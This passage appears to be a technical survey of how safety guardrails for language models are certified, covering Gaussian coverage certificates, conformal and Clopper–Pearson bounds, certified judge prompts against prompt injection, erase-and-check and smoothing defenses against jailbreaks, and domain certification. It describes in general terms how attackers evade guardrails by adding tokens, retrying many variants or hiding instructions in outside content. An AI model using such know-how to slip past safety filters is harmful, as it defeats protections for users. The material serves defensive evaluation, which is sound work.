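Another weakness of Llama's certificate is that its diagonal covariance matrices ignore correlations between coordinates. This leaves each cloud's average logit correct but can badly distort the spread. In the three-prompt example, the two coordinates tend to rise together, and because their weights have opposite signs, their effects partly cancel. A diagonal matrix leaves out this cancellation, so the standard deviation rises from 1.70 with the full matrix to 2.62, and the coverage falls from 0.975 to 0.90, though the classifier still flags all three prompts. If the second weight were 2 instead of −2, the diagonal matrix would overstate coverage.

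Kezins and colleagues acknowledge the problem but suggest that diagonal matrices may understate the true spread. For clouds centered above the threshold, that would make the reported coverage too high. Llama's true coverage would then be below 0.80, further from its measured recall of 1.00. Ignored correlations could explain the gap only if the diagonal matrices mostly overstated the spread, as in the example.

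Counting how many of the 10,000 construction prompts each classifier flags at its threshold would separate most of these explanations. Kezins and colleagues already had the prompts' scores, so the count needs no new experiment. If BERT flags about 5,500, the bell curve is a good fit at that threshold and the evaluation records are unrepresentative. If it flags about 8,600, the records are representative and the curve is wrong. A number in between would mean both problems contribute.

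For Llama, a count near 8,000 would also support the certificate. If the count is close to 10,000, recalculating coverage would show whether the ignored correlations caused the error. The recalculation keeps the three clouds' membership weights but replaces each diagonal estimate of the spread with the weighted variance of the actual logits. The correlations are the cause if coverage rises to match the count. If it stays near 0.80, bell curves are the wrong shape for Llama's logits.

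A low count would still not prove the classifier is at fault, because some of ToxiGen's "toxic" records are not toxic to a human reader.

### What the probability refers to

A coverage of 0.90 means that the head has a 0.90 probability of flagging a vector drawn at random from the fitted mixture, but the classifier may catch a different share of the harmful prompts that users type.

The draws may not resemble the vectors that text produces. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that nearly all final-layer vectors for the last token in the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B have a length of about 140, and it models them as directions on a sphere. A Gaussian that spreads in every direction gives any such surface a probability of zero, so if the head takes normalized vectors as input, almost every draw is one that no text can produce. This embedding gap matters less here than it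 does for a box, because the certificate uses only the logits, and a bell curve can describe the logits of real prompts well even when no text could produce the sampled vectors.

A more serious problem is that Kezins and colleagues estimate the distribution from examples and then treat it as exact, with no allowance for error in the fit. Most probabilistic verification assumes the distribution is known. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), for example, assumes Gaussian input noise with known mean and covariance, and estimates how often a deep network's output will stay within safe limits. The difficulty there is the network, which makes an exact calculation intractable. With a linear head, the exact calculation takes one line, and the only difficulty is getting the distribution right.

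A certificate can account for uncertainty in the fitted model. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also builds its model from data, but uses confidence intervals for the model's probabilities instead of single estimates, so its safety guarantee comes with a stated level of confidence that the real system falls within the model. The guardrail certificates have no confidence level. For BERT, ordinary sampling error would be small, about 0.4 percentage points if the logits were normal and the 10,000 prompts were a random sample. A confidence level that covered only this error would be misleading, because it would leave out the error from assuming that the logits are normal.

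For a single full-covariance cloud, Cantelli's inequality gives a guarantee that doesn't assume a bell curve. It limits how much of any distribution can lie far below its average. If the average logit is k standard deviations above the threshold, at least k²/(1 + k²) of the construction prompts must score above the threshold. For BERT's coverage of 1.00, k is at least 2.576, so the classifier must flag at least 87% of them. For the coverage of 0.55, k is 0.126 and the guaranteed share is under 2%. The gap between each guaranteed share and the published figure depends on the bell-curve assumption. Counting the flagged prompts directly would give the exact share at both thresholds, though only for those 10,000 prompts.

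## Guarantees from held-out samples of harmful prompts

If the tested prompts are a random sample of a larger population, the developer can use the number flagged to bound how often the classifier misses harmful prompts in that population. Otherwise, the count applies only to the prompts tested. The developer doesn't need to define a region, fit a distribution or access the classifier's internal vectors. Statisticians call such a guarantee distribution-free because it holds for any population.

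### From a count of misses to a bound

Suppose a developer draws n harmful prompts independently from a population, and nobody has used them to train or tune the classifier. The classifier misses k of them. Its true miss rate, q, is the share of the population it would miss.

The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is the miss rate at which a result as good as k misses or fewer would have only a 5% chance. Any higher miss rate would make the result even less likely. With no misses the calculation is short. The chance of catching all n prompts is (1 − q)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives

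q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Misses | Prompts | Observed miss rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 14 | 100 | 14% | 21% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 1.2% |

The confidence level describes the procedure. Over many repeated samples, at most 5% would give a bound below the true miss rate.

If the threshold had been fixed in advance, the second row would imply that BERT's recall at its optimal threshold is at least 79% on the population those 100 records came from. But Kezins and colleagues chose the threshold using the same records. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality accounts for this by covering every threshold at once. It adds √(ln 20/(2n)) to the observed miss rate, which is 12 percentage points for 100 records, so the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 21% to 26%.

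The pessimistic threshold needs no such allowance, because the ordinary bound for zero misses holds even though the same records determined the threshold. The threshold equals the lowest score among the 100 harmful records, so its true miss rate exceeds 3% only if all 100 came from the top 97% of harmful scores. The chance of that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%.

All these figures assume independent draws. But ToxiGen statements that GPT-3 wrote from the same examples may resemble one another, so 10,000 of them can carry much less information than 10,000 unrelated prompts.

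### Choosing a threshold to meet a target

A developer often starts from a target, such as missing at most 5% of harmful prompts, and wants the highest threshold that meets it. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a rule for this. It assigns each calibration prompt a loss that can only fall as the guardrail gets stricter. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) lists the false-negative rate among the losses that qualify. For a guardrail, the loss can be 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and the rule then picks the highest threshold at which

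(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target and k is the number of misses at that threshold.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen prompt as a miss. To see why this works, suppose we could add that prompt to the calibration set and choose a threshold that misses at most a share α of all n + 1 prompts. If the prompts are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely, the new prompt is no more likely than any other to be missed, so its chance of getting through is at most α. The actual rule's threshold is never more lenient than this one, so the same limit applies.

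*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the guarantee averages over both the calibration data and the new prompt, so it is weaker than a guarantee about one particular threshold. With 100 calibration prompts and a 5% target, the rule allows four misses. If the scores have no ties, the chosen threshold has a true miss rate above 5% in about 44% of calibration samples, and lower rates in the other samples keep the average below 5%. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the deployed threshold meets the target can allow only one miss in 100.

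### Choosing among system prompts

Some guardrails have no threshold to adjust. A developer can use a general-purpose language model as a judge with a system prompt that tells it to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. Many hosted models do not return the probabilities behind that answer, so the developer can change only the wording of the prompt. Wordings have no natural order from lenient to strict, so the argument above does not apply.

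*Learn then Test* (2021) handles such cases by testing each candidate separately against the null hypothesis that its miss rate exceeds α. The developer calculates how likely the observed result would be under that hypothesis and accepts the candidate only if the probability is small enough.

When a developer tests many candidates, a bad one can pass by luck. Suppose 20 system prompts all have miss rates just above the limit, and each has a 10% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes two remedies. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the candidates, so each of the 20 gets 0.5%. The other remedy fixes an order in advance, tests each candidate at the full 10% and stops at the first failure.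 It suits thresholds, which a developer can test from strictest to most lenient. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead addresses losses that do not fall steadily, and bounds the average loss by the target plus some slack.

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bonferroni approach to guardrails. Its first method, CPS, uses an automatic prompt optimizer to write 20 system prompts from training data. It then calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound for each prompt on separate certification data. Of the prompts whose bound is within the target, it picks the one that passes the most benign text. The overall confidence level is 90%.

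The correction is larger when there are fewer examples. The smallest set of harmful certification examples for prompt injection has 149 entries. A system prompt can miss at most five of them, or 3.4%, and still be certified at a 10% limit. With the 903 examples in the larger set, it can miss 67, or 7.4%.

CPS also has nothing to offer if none of its 20 prompts passes. The second method, CRISP, therefore rewrites prompts in response to earlier certification results. This breaks the ordinary correction, because the candidates now depend on the data that tests them. CRISP limits the damage by restricting what the search learns:

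1. It calculates a bound from the training data. If that already exceeds the target, it rejects the prompt without consulting the certification data.
2. Otherwise it compares the training bound with the certification bound. If the training bound is the more cautious one, it releases that figure, so the search learns only that the check passed.
3. If the check fails, it releases a rounded estimate from the certification data and charges the failure to a limited budget.

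Because the released information is coarse, Jawad and colleagues can treat every possible course of the search as a branch of a tree that is fixed before anyone looks at the certification data. They divide the permitted error among the branches so that the total error stays within 10%.

Both methods were tested on four datasets. BIPIA contains outside content, some with hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. Deepset contains direct injections and jailbreaks. The other two test whether a judge catches replies that leak a confidential system prompt or private information. The table gives results on separate test data with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini as the judge.

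| Dataset | Target miss rate | CPS: missed | CPS: benign passed | CRISP: missed | CRISP: benign passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 10% | none certified | – | 1% | 78% |
| BIPIA | 20% | none certified | – | 14% | 85% |
| BIPIA | 30% | 17% | 86% | 18% | 89% |
| Deepset | 10% | none certified | – | 4% | 94% |
| Deepset | 20% | 9% | 99% | 5% | 99% |
| Deepset | 30% | 15% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
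| System-prompt leaks | 30% | 21% | 78% | 8% | 60% |
| Private information | 30% | 15% | 97% | 22% | 96% |

Every certified prompt met its target with both judges, gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-4o-mini. With gpt-5.4-mini, the unoptimized starting prompt missed 38% of BIPIA's attacks and 35% of Deepset's. Some test sets are small, though. Deepset's has 55 harmful examples, so a 4% miss rate means two misses.

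Jawad and colleagues also repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random splits of BIPIA, with gpt-4o-mini as the judge. CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits at the 20% miss-rate target and in all 50 at the 30% target, and no certified prompt exceeded its target on test data. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the targets. The method is conservative and probably blocks some benign text that a less strict prompt would have passed. Because all the splits reuse one pool of attacks, they test the statistical guarantee but not how well the prompts work on new kinds of attack.

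Even the strictest target in these experiments allows one attack in ten to get through. Certifying a single prompt to a target of 0.1% at 95% confidence would require about 3,000 harmful examples with no misses, and more with a correction for 20 prompts.

### Bounding false alarms

The same reasoning can limit how often a classifier blocks harmless text. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested this on email, where the classifier must flag phishing and spam. The researchers scored 2,000 legitimate emails and compared each new email with them. If r of the 2,000 score at least as high as the new email, its conformal p-value is (r + 1)/2,001. The classifier flags an email only if this value is at most 0.01, which means that at most 19 of the 2,000 score at least as high. This limits false alarms to 1% of legitimate emails on average.

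They compared this rule with an ordinary threshold tuned for 1% false alarms on validation data.

| Classifier | Ordinary threshold: false alarms | Ordinary threshold: recall | Conformal rule: false alarms | Conformal rule: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

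The rule brought Claude's false alarms within the target, but Claude's recall fell by about six percentage points. GPT-4o's recall fell far more because it used only ten distinct scores. Many emails had the same score, which left few possible cutoffs and forced a very strict one. Averaging three runs with some randomness produced 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2%, with 0.5% false alarms. Calibration can improve the cutoff but not the classifier's ability to tell the two kinds of email apart.

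### Targets that no calibration can reach

A sound method may certify nothing if the underlying model is too inaccurate. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies systems that answer only when a confidence score is high enough and otherwise abstain. Suppose the model's average loss is μ, the target for the answers it gives is α, and no loss exceeds 1. If μ is above α, the system must abstain on at least

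(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of inputs. The proof is one line of averaging. If the system answers a share p of inputs with an average loss of at most α, and the loss on the rest is at most 1, then μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives the limit.

A guardrail could abstain by sending a prompt to a human reviewer. The unoptimized BIPIA judge missed 38% of attacks. To lower the miss rate to 10% among the attacks it decides itself, it would have to refer at least 31% of attacks to a reviewer. That minimum is achievable only if the confidence score used for referral selects only attacks the judge would have missed.

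Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. With targets of 20% or less, the most successful of three statistical bounds certified 80 of them, or 11%. None of the 80 exceeded its target on test data from the same source.

When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, the systems exceeded their 10% target in 14 of 16 cases, and a method that adjusts the threshold during use did no better. The models' average loss on the new data was at least 40%, so only heavy abstention could have met the target. A monitor that received the true result for every input, including those it abstained on, met the target in all 16 cases. Kotte also proves that no method that sometimes answers, and sees results only for the answers it gives, can guarantee meeting the target under arbitrary changes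 in the data. Most guardrails get no more feedback than this, because nobody routinely checks whether the prompts they pass were harmful.

### Harm as an oracle defines it

All these guarantees need someone or something to label each example as harmful or not. Computer scientists call this labeler an oracle, though its labels can be wrong. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) allow the oracle to be a word list, a classifier or a human moderator.

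Nazeri and colleagues bound a different quantity, the probability that a language model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. Sampling responses works poorly when harm is rare, because a sample with no harmful responses gives a lower bound of zero. They instead explore the tree of possible responses token by token, favoring branches whose internal vectors point in a direction associated with harm. When the oracle labels a branch harmful, they add its exact probability to a running total. Unexplored branches can only add to this total, so the total is a lower bound with no statistical error.

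In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for Python packages to hack a neighbor's Wi-Fi. Sampling found no harmful responses and gave an interval of 0 to 9.2% for the probability of a harmful response. The tree search proved that this probability was at least 0.000004%. But the tree search's bound can be extremely loose. For a prompt about robbing a bank, sampling from Llama 3.1 8B gave a lower bound of 2.4% in one setting, while the tree search gave 0.0000004%.

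The oracle in the Wi-Fi experiment was a list of three names, including Scapy, a common tool for analyzing network traffic, so a response that warned against hacking and then mentioned Scapy counted as harmful. The bound is mathematically sound, but it applies to the chance that a listed name appears in a response.

A classifier used as the oracle creates a worse problem if it is also the guardrail under test, because every harmful text it misses then counts as harmless and its measured miss rate is zero. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) has a milder version of this dependence. It uses conformal risk control to decide when a helpful model can act alone and when a more cautious "guardian" model should choose. It calculates the loss from the guardian's scores, so the guarantee is only as good as the guardian's judgment.

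### An average compared with a claim about every point

A sample bound puts an upper limit on the share of a population that the classifier misses, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier catches any particular prompt. A region certificate, given by an UNSAT verdict, holds for every point in the region, but it doesn't show how many real prompts fall there.

A random sample of harmful prompts can be used to estimate region recall, the share of harmful prompts that fall inside the region. If the region is certified, the classifier flags every prompt inside it, so classifier recall is at least as high as region recall. But this never gives a higher estimate than counting the flagged prompts in the sample directly, because the direct count also includes any flagged prompts outside the region.

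The difference can be large. Llama-3.1-8B's single box contained 23 of 100 unseen harmful records. If the box had been certified, this count would have shown with 95% confidence that the classifier catches at least 16% of such records. The classifier's scores on its 100 harmful evaluation records show that it catches at least 97% of records like those.

The region certificate has one advantage over a sample bound. It holds for any prompt inside the region, no matter who wrote it or how rare or cleverly designed it is, while a sample bound covers only prompts drawn from the same distribution as the calibration prompts.

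### When future prompts are different

Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate email from one collection and tested it on another, and its false-alarm rate rose to 2.1%, twice the target. They also give a general limit on the error rate when the distribution changes. If the new distribution differs from the old by ε in total variation distance (the largest difference in probability the two assign to any set of inputs), the error rate is at most α + ε, where α is the target rate.

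This is useful for gradual change but gives no protection against an attacker. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of harmful prompts, and an attacker finds some of those and sends only those. The classifier then misses every prompt it receives, even though the original guarantee was correct. The attacker's prompts and the calibration prompts differ by at least 0.99, so the limit on the miss rate is at least 100%.

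An attacker may not need much skill to find a prompt that the guardrail misses, because they can keep trying. If each variant of a request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 variants got through would be 63%. Legitimate users have no reason to search for text that the guardrail wrongly blocks, so this problem affects a limit on false alarms less than a limit on misses.

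Jawad and colleagues say that their certificates do not cover such attackers, but they tested repeated attempts. They took 30 attacks from BIPIA and made up to 100 variants of each, using changes such as scrambling letters, changing capitals and adding harmless text. An attack succeeded if the judge, gpt-4o-mini, allowed any variant. With a system prompt from one ordinary optimizer, 80% of attacks succeeded within 40 variants. With the CRISP prompt certified for a 10% miss rate, at most 7% succeeded within 100.

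That is encouraging, but it is only two attacks out of 30, and the 95% upper bound on the underlying rate is about 20%. The variants came from a fixed list that didn't respond to what the judge had blocked. The CRISP prompt certified at that target for the same judge also blocked 42% of BIPIA's harmless content, which may largely explain why so few variants got past it.

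## Guarantees that start from the text

A sample bound doesn't cover prompts that someone alters on purpose to get past the classifier. To cover these, a developer can choose a harmful prompt and a kind of change, such as adding up to 20 tokens, and prove that the guardrail flags every text the change can produce. A user could type any text in this set, so any failure in it is one that could occur in use, whereas a failure in a box of vectors may be at a point that no text produces.

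### Erasing what an attacker may have added

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of this kind called erase-and-check. To defend against an attacker who may add up to d tokens to the end of a prompt, it runs an ordinary safety filter on the prompt as received, then without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these d + 1 versions.

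The proof is short. If someone adds m tokens to a prompt P, and m is at most d, then erasing the last m tokens gives back exactly P. So if the filter flags P, the procedure flags the altered prompt, whatever the added tokens are. Averaging over a set of harmful prompts gives the theorem:

share of altered prompts that erase-and-check flags ≥ share of original prompts that the filter flags

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ 20-token endings, and the procedure covers all of them with 21 runs of the filter. The procedure works with any filter and needs no access to the filter's internal vectors.

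The developer only has to measure the filter's recall on unaltered prompts to get a certificate. Kumar and colleagues did this for two filters on AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 prompts. A small DistilBERT model trained for the task flagged all 120 of its test prompts. These figures are also the certified accuracies under attack. Prompts that a filter misses in their original form get no guarantee.

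If the 120 prompts were a random sample, the Clopper–Pearson bound would put DistilBERT's miss rate at no more than 2.5%, with 95% confidence. The erase-and-check theorem extends that limit to every version of those prompts with up to d added tokens, including versions an attacker designs after studying the filter.

The theorem assumes that the attacker only adds tokens. If the attacker rewords part of P, erasing tokens cannot restore the original. The developer must also know where the additions can go. If one block of up to d tokens can appear anywhere in an n-token prompt, the procedure must check roughly n × d versions. DistilBERT did this in 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens. If up to d added tokens can be scattered through the prompt, the number of versions grows as nᵈ, and the time rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 28 seconds for six.

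Checking more versions of a prompt also creates more chances for a false alarm. The harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?" begins with "How do I kill a", which a filter might flag. Kumar and colleagues therefore included shortened safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data. With up to 30 tokens erased from the end, DistilBERT let through more than 98% of safe prompts and Llama 2 more than 97%. ChatGPT wrote those safe prompts, so the rates for real users' questions could differ.

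### Voting over incomplete copies

Some smoothing designs cover replaced tokens as well as added ones. The system makes many copies of a prompt, hides a random part of each, classifies every copy and takes a majority vote. An altered token can affect only the copies where it isn't hidden.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply this to Llama-3-8B. Suppose the user's text has N tokens and each copy shows k of them, chosen at random. If an attacker replaces r tokens, the chance that a copy shows none of the replacements is

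ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. Such a copy looks the same for the original and the altered prompt, so it gets the same verdict. The attacker can therefore change at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes. For example, if each copy shows five of 50 tokens and the attacker replaces three, ρ is about 0.72. A classifier that flags 90% of the original's copies must still flag at least 62% after any three replacements, so the majority verdict stands.

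In general, the leading verdict's share p_A can fall by at most 1 − ρ, and the runner-up's share p_B can rise by at most 1 − ρ. The verdict is safe if

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ)

Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem states a weaker one, p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ, which their algorithm also uses. The weaker condition is wrong. Suppose each copy shows 70% of the tokens and the attacker replaces one, so ρ is 0.3. If the vote on the original is unanimous, the margin is 1, above the required 0.4, and the algorithm issues a certificate. But 70% of the copies now show the replaced token, and the classifier could change its verdict on all of them.

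The mistake invalidates the certified sizes in the paper. A margin can't exceed 1, so the correct condition requires ρ to be above one half. With 70% of tokens visible, that rules out certifying even one replacement, yet Cheng and colleagues report a median of eight tokens in one table and an average of 14.6 in another. Even the weaker condition would allow at most seven, given the 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence they used. With 10% visible, they report a median of 28, while the correct condition allows at most six. Showing so little of the text also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, to 34%, compared with 68% when 70% of tokens were visible.

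The paper's attack tests don't depend on the theorem. The success rate of GCG, an automated attack, fell from 84.2% to 1.2% with 70% of tokens visible, but this result applies only to the attacks tested. The proof covers only token replacements, although the paper's threat model includes insertions and deletions. Inserting one token shifts every later token, so a position-by-position comparison may count all of them as changed.

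*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar theorem for replaced words, in which replacing up to d words moves any verdict's share of the vote by at most γΔ, where Δ is 1 − ρ for d replacements. The verdict is therefore stable if its lead exceeds 2γΔ. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, represents how well the meaning survives when the system fills in hidden words. At γ = 1, this condition matches the correct one above. A smaller γ certifies more replacements, but the guarantee holds only if γ is a true upper limit for every possible replacement.

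Wang and colleagues tested CluCERT with ChatGPT-3.5, using 1,000 copies of each text. At 95% confidence, they report average certified sizes of 1.58 words for sentiment, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for math problems. None of these tasks is harm detection. CluCERT produced the copies in about a seventh of the time an earlier method needed, because it fills each gap with a synonym from a word list instead of using a language model.

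This shortcut causes a problem for the proof, because two copies are sure to match only if the filling depends only on the visible words. CluCERT picks synonyms of the hidden word, so a replaced word can influence a copy even while it is hidden. A language model also prunes each text to its most important words before the voting starts, and the certified size applies to the pruned text. Replacing one word in the user's original text could change which words the model keeps.

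Smoothing theorems guarantee that a verdict stays the same, whether or not it was right. Some work also defines the verdict by a proxy. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) derives smoothing certificates by treating the attacker's task as a knapsack problem, in which the attacker has a limited amount of probability to shift and uses it where it lowers the safety score most. In its language-model example, that score is the probability that the model does not output "sure", so the guarantee is about one word that often begins a compliant answer.

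### Certifying what is permitted

Nobody can list every harmful answer a medical chatbot might give, but its developer can collect medical text. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents VALID, a method that uses such text to avoid defining harm directly. VALID limits how likely a chatbot is to give a particular response outside its permitted subject, whatever the user types.

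VALID uses two models. A large general model, L, writes the responses. A small guide model, G, learns only from permitted text and assigns each response y a probability G(y) without seeing the user's prompt x. The system draws a response from L and returns it only if

L(y given x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

where N is the number of tokens in the response and k sets how strict the test is. If the response fails, the system draws again, up to T times in total, and then abstains.

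The theorem is that for every prompt, the system returns y with probability at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). If L's probability of writing y is more than 2^(kN) × G(y), the system never returns y. Otherwise each draw produces y with at most that probability, and T draws multiply it by at most T. The bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so no prompt can raise it.

For example, if G assigns a probability of 0.01 to each token of a ten-token off-topic response, the bound with k = 2 and T = 1 is 2²⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. The system rejects this response when the prompt makes L likely to write it, and can output it only on prompts where L would almost never write it.

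In the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B and the guide was a GPT-2-style model with 184 million parameters. At a setting that wrongly rejected 10% of medical responses, 95% of the off-topic test responses had bounds below 10⁻¹⁰. Requiring a bound of 10⁻⁵ for every response in the off-topic set lowered accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, from 73.4% to 66.7%, and requiring 10⁻¹⁰ lowered it to 47.7%.

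Each of these bounds applies to one exact response, and a forbidden answer may have an enormous number of wordings. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds for all forbidden texts is intractable, and instead use the largest bound in a finite set of off-topic responses. They suggest that a developer who serves ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year should aim for a bound of about 10⁻⁹. That target is right for a single response, but for a set of 1,000 responses the same certificate allows about 300 forbidden responses a year.

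The theorem implies a bound on all forbidden N-token responses together, which is T × 2^(kN) times the probability that G generates one of them. But k was 5.35 at the setting that best separated medical from off-topic responses, so for 20 tokens the factor 2^(kN) is about 10³². The bound would be useful only if G's probability of generating a forbidden response were below 10⁻³², and no feasible amount of sampling could confirm that.

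*Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian et al., 2026) keeps the theorem but changes the guide. Its method, PRISM, fine-tunes a pretrained one-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 medical responses and about as many off-topic ones. One version, PRISM-BC, replaces G(y) with a classifier's score, which the proof allows because it never requires G to be a probability. PRISM-BC's accuracy on PubMedQA was 72.4% with certificates at both 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 72.5% without a certificate.

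Those figures are not very remarkable, because an ordinary filter that checks only the response and always blocks y reduces the probability of y to zero for every prompt. A very small bound from a classifier's score shows little more than that the classifier labels the listed response as off-topic. It doesn't show how the classifier would score unlisted forbidden responses.

The choice of list may also affect how much certification reduces accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report 31.8% for VALID at 10⁻⁵, less than half the figure Emde and colleagues report. If the two groups certified against different off-topic sets, that could explain the gap, because the least favorable response in the set determines k.

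A response can stay on topic and still be harmful. Zhang and colleagues reversed the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and had a language model write convincing explanations for the false ones. VALID detected these false answers with an AUC of about 0.80 and PRISM-BC with an AUC of 0.92, while both scored 0.97 or higher on real off-topic conversations. Neither guide sees the question, which is also a problem because the same answer can be good for one question and bad for another. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a good answer about filing taxes but terrible advice about showering.

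### Carrying bounds through the whole transformer

Erase-and-check, smoothing and VALID treat the model as a black box. A verifier can instead follow a range of inputs through every layer to the final score, including the layers that the head-only proof leaves out.

The usual technique is linear relaxation. For each operation that isn't a weighted sum, the verifier finds one weighted sum that is never above it and another that is never below it. Because the bounds are weighted sums, the verifier can substitute one layer's bounds into the next, working back from the output, until it has a single weighted sum of the input that is never above the final score. The same one-line formula used for a linear head then gives the lowest value of that sum over a ball of inputs.

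*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as still "at a very early stage". A major difficulty is that attention multiplies quantities that can both vary. Suppose x stays within a of its midpoint m_x, and y within b of m_y. Then (x − m_x)(y − m_y) is never below −ab, which rearranges to

xy ≥ m_y·x + m_x·y − m_x·m_y − ab

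The right side is flat and lies below the true product by ab on average, if x and y are spread evenly over their ranges. Doubling both ranges quadruples the gap, which is why the bounds loosen quickly from one attention layer to the next.

Attention also applies a softmax to many scores at once. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) finds the exact minimum of a weighted sum of softmax outputs when each score has its own range. This removes one source of slack, but the calculation lets the scores vary independently, so the worst combination may be one that no input produces.

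In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tighten the bound on products. They first find curved bounds, which reduce the average gap from ab to two-thirds of ab, and then use flat surfaces that touch the curves. The verifier searches for the point of contact that gives the best bound on the final score. A second version, which blends two flat bounds from earlier work, usually did better.

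They tested both on classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. The models had vectors of 256 entries and one to three attention layers, compared with 12 layers in the smallest standard BERT. In each test, they changed one token's input vector and looked for the largest distance at which the verifier could prove that the verdict stays the same. The table gives average distances for the blended version and the earlier method.

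| Attention layers | Yelp reviews: earlier method | Yelp reviews: blended bounds | SST reviews: earlier method | SST reviews: blended bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.307 | 0.323 | 0.466 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.329 | 0.336 |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.142 | 0.271 | 0.279 |

For Yelp, the certified distance with three layers is less than half the distance with one. Looser bounds probably explain part of the drop, but the models were trained separately, and the deeper ones may actually be more sensitive. A query on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, and finding the largest distance took about 15 queries, so finding it for one token in one sentence could take 25 minutes.

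The problem of unreachable points recurs here. The theorem covers every vector within the certified distance of the token's own vector, but the original sentence is the only text guaranteed to be in that set.

### Who decides that the covered texts are harmful

| Certificate | What the theorem covers | Where the judgment of harm comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Every text made by adding up to d tokens to a prompt that the filter flags | The label on the original prompt |
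| Smoothing, with a correct margin | Every text made by replacing up to r tokens | The label on the original prompt |
| Domain certification | Every prompt, for one exact response at a time | The developer's choice of permitted and forbidden text |
| Whole-transformer bounds | Every vector near one token's vector | The label on the original text |

Except for domain certification, these methods apply a person's label for one text to all its neighbors, though the label may be wrong for some of them. Suppose a parent pastes a hateful sentence and adds "My son received this message. Should I tell his school?" If the addition has no more than d tokens and the filter flags the sentence on its own, erase-and-check must also block the parent's question.

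Smoothing can fail in the opposite direction. "You can trust anyone from that country" differs from "You can't trust anyone from that country" by one word. If a classifier passes the first sentence with a valid certificate that covers replacing any one word, the theorem guarantees that it also passes the second.

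## What an UNSAT verdict leaves uncovered when harm depends on meaning

Every box around the toxic prompts came out SAT. Suppose instead that one had been certified, so that the head provably flags every point in a harmful region R. The developer would like to conclude that the classifier blocks every harmful text. That takes two premises:

- Membership: every harmful text has a representation inside R.
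- Flagging: the head flags every point in R.

The corner formula proves that the classifier flags every point in R. Whether harmful texts fall inside R depends on the transformer, the texts people write and what counts as harm, none of which the formula covers. If a harmful text falls outside R, the classifier may still flag it, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

No choice of R closes this gap. Once R is certified, proving that every harmful text falls in R would also prove that the classifier flags every harmful text, so it is at least as hard as proving the conclusion the developer wanted. The largest certified region is the whole half-space that the head flags, and a text falls in it exactly when the classifier flags that text.

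### Harms missing from the construction set

Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that a category of harm absent from the construction set, as privacy violations are from their toxicity data, gets no region and therefore no certificate. The classifiers might still flag such prompts, but the verdict gives no information about whether they do.

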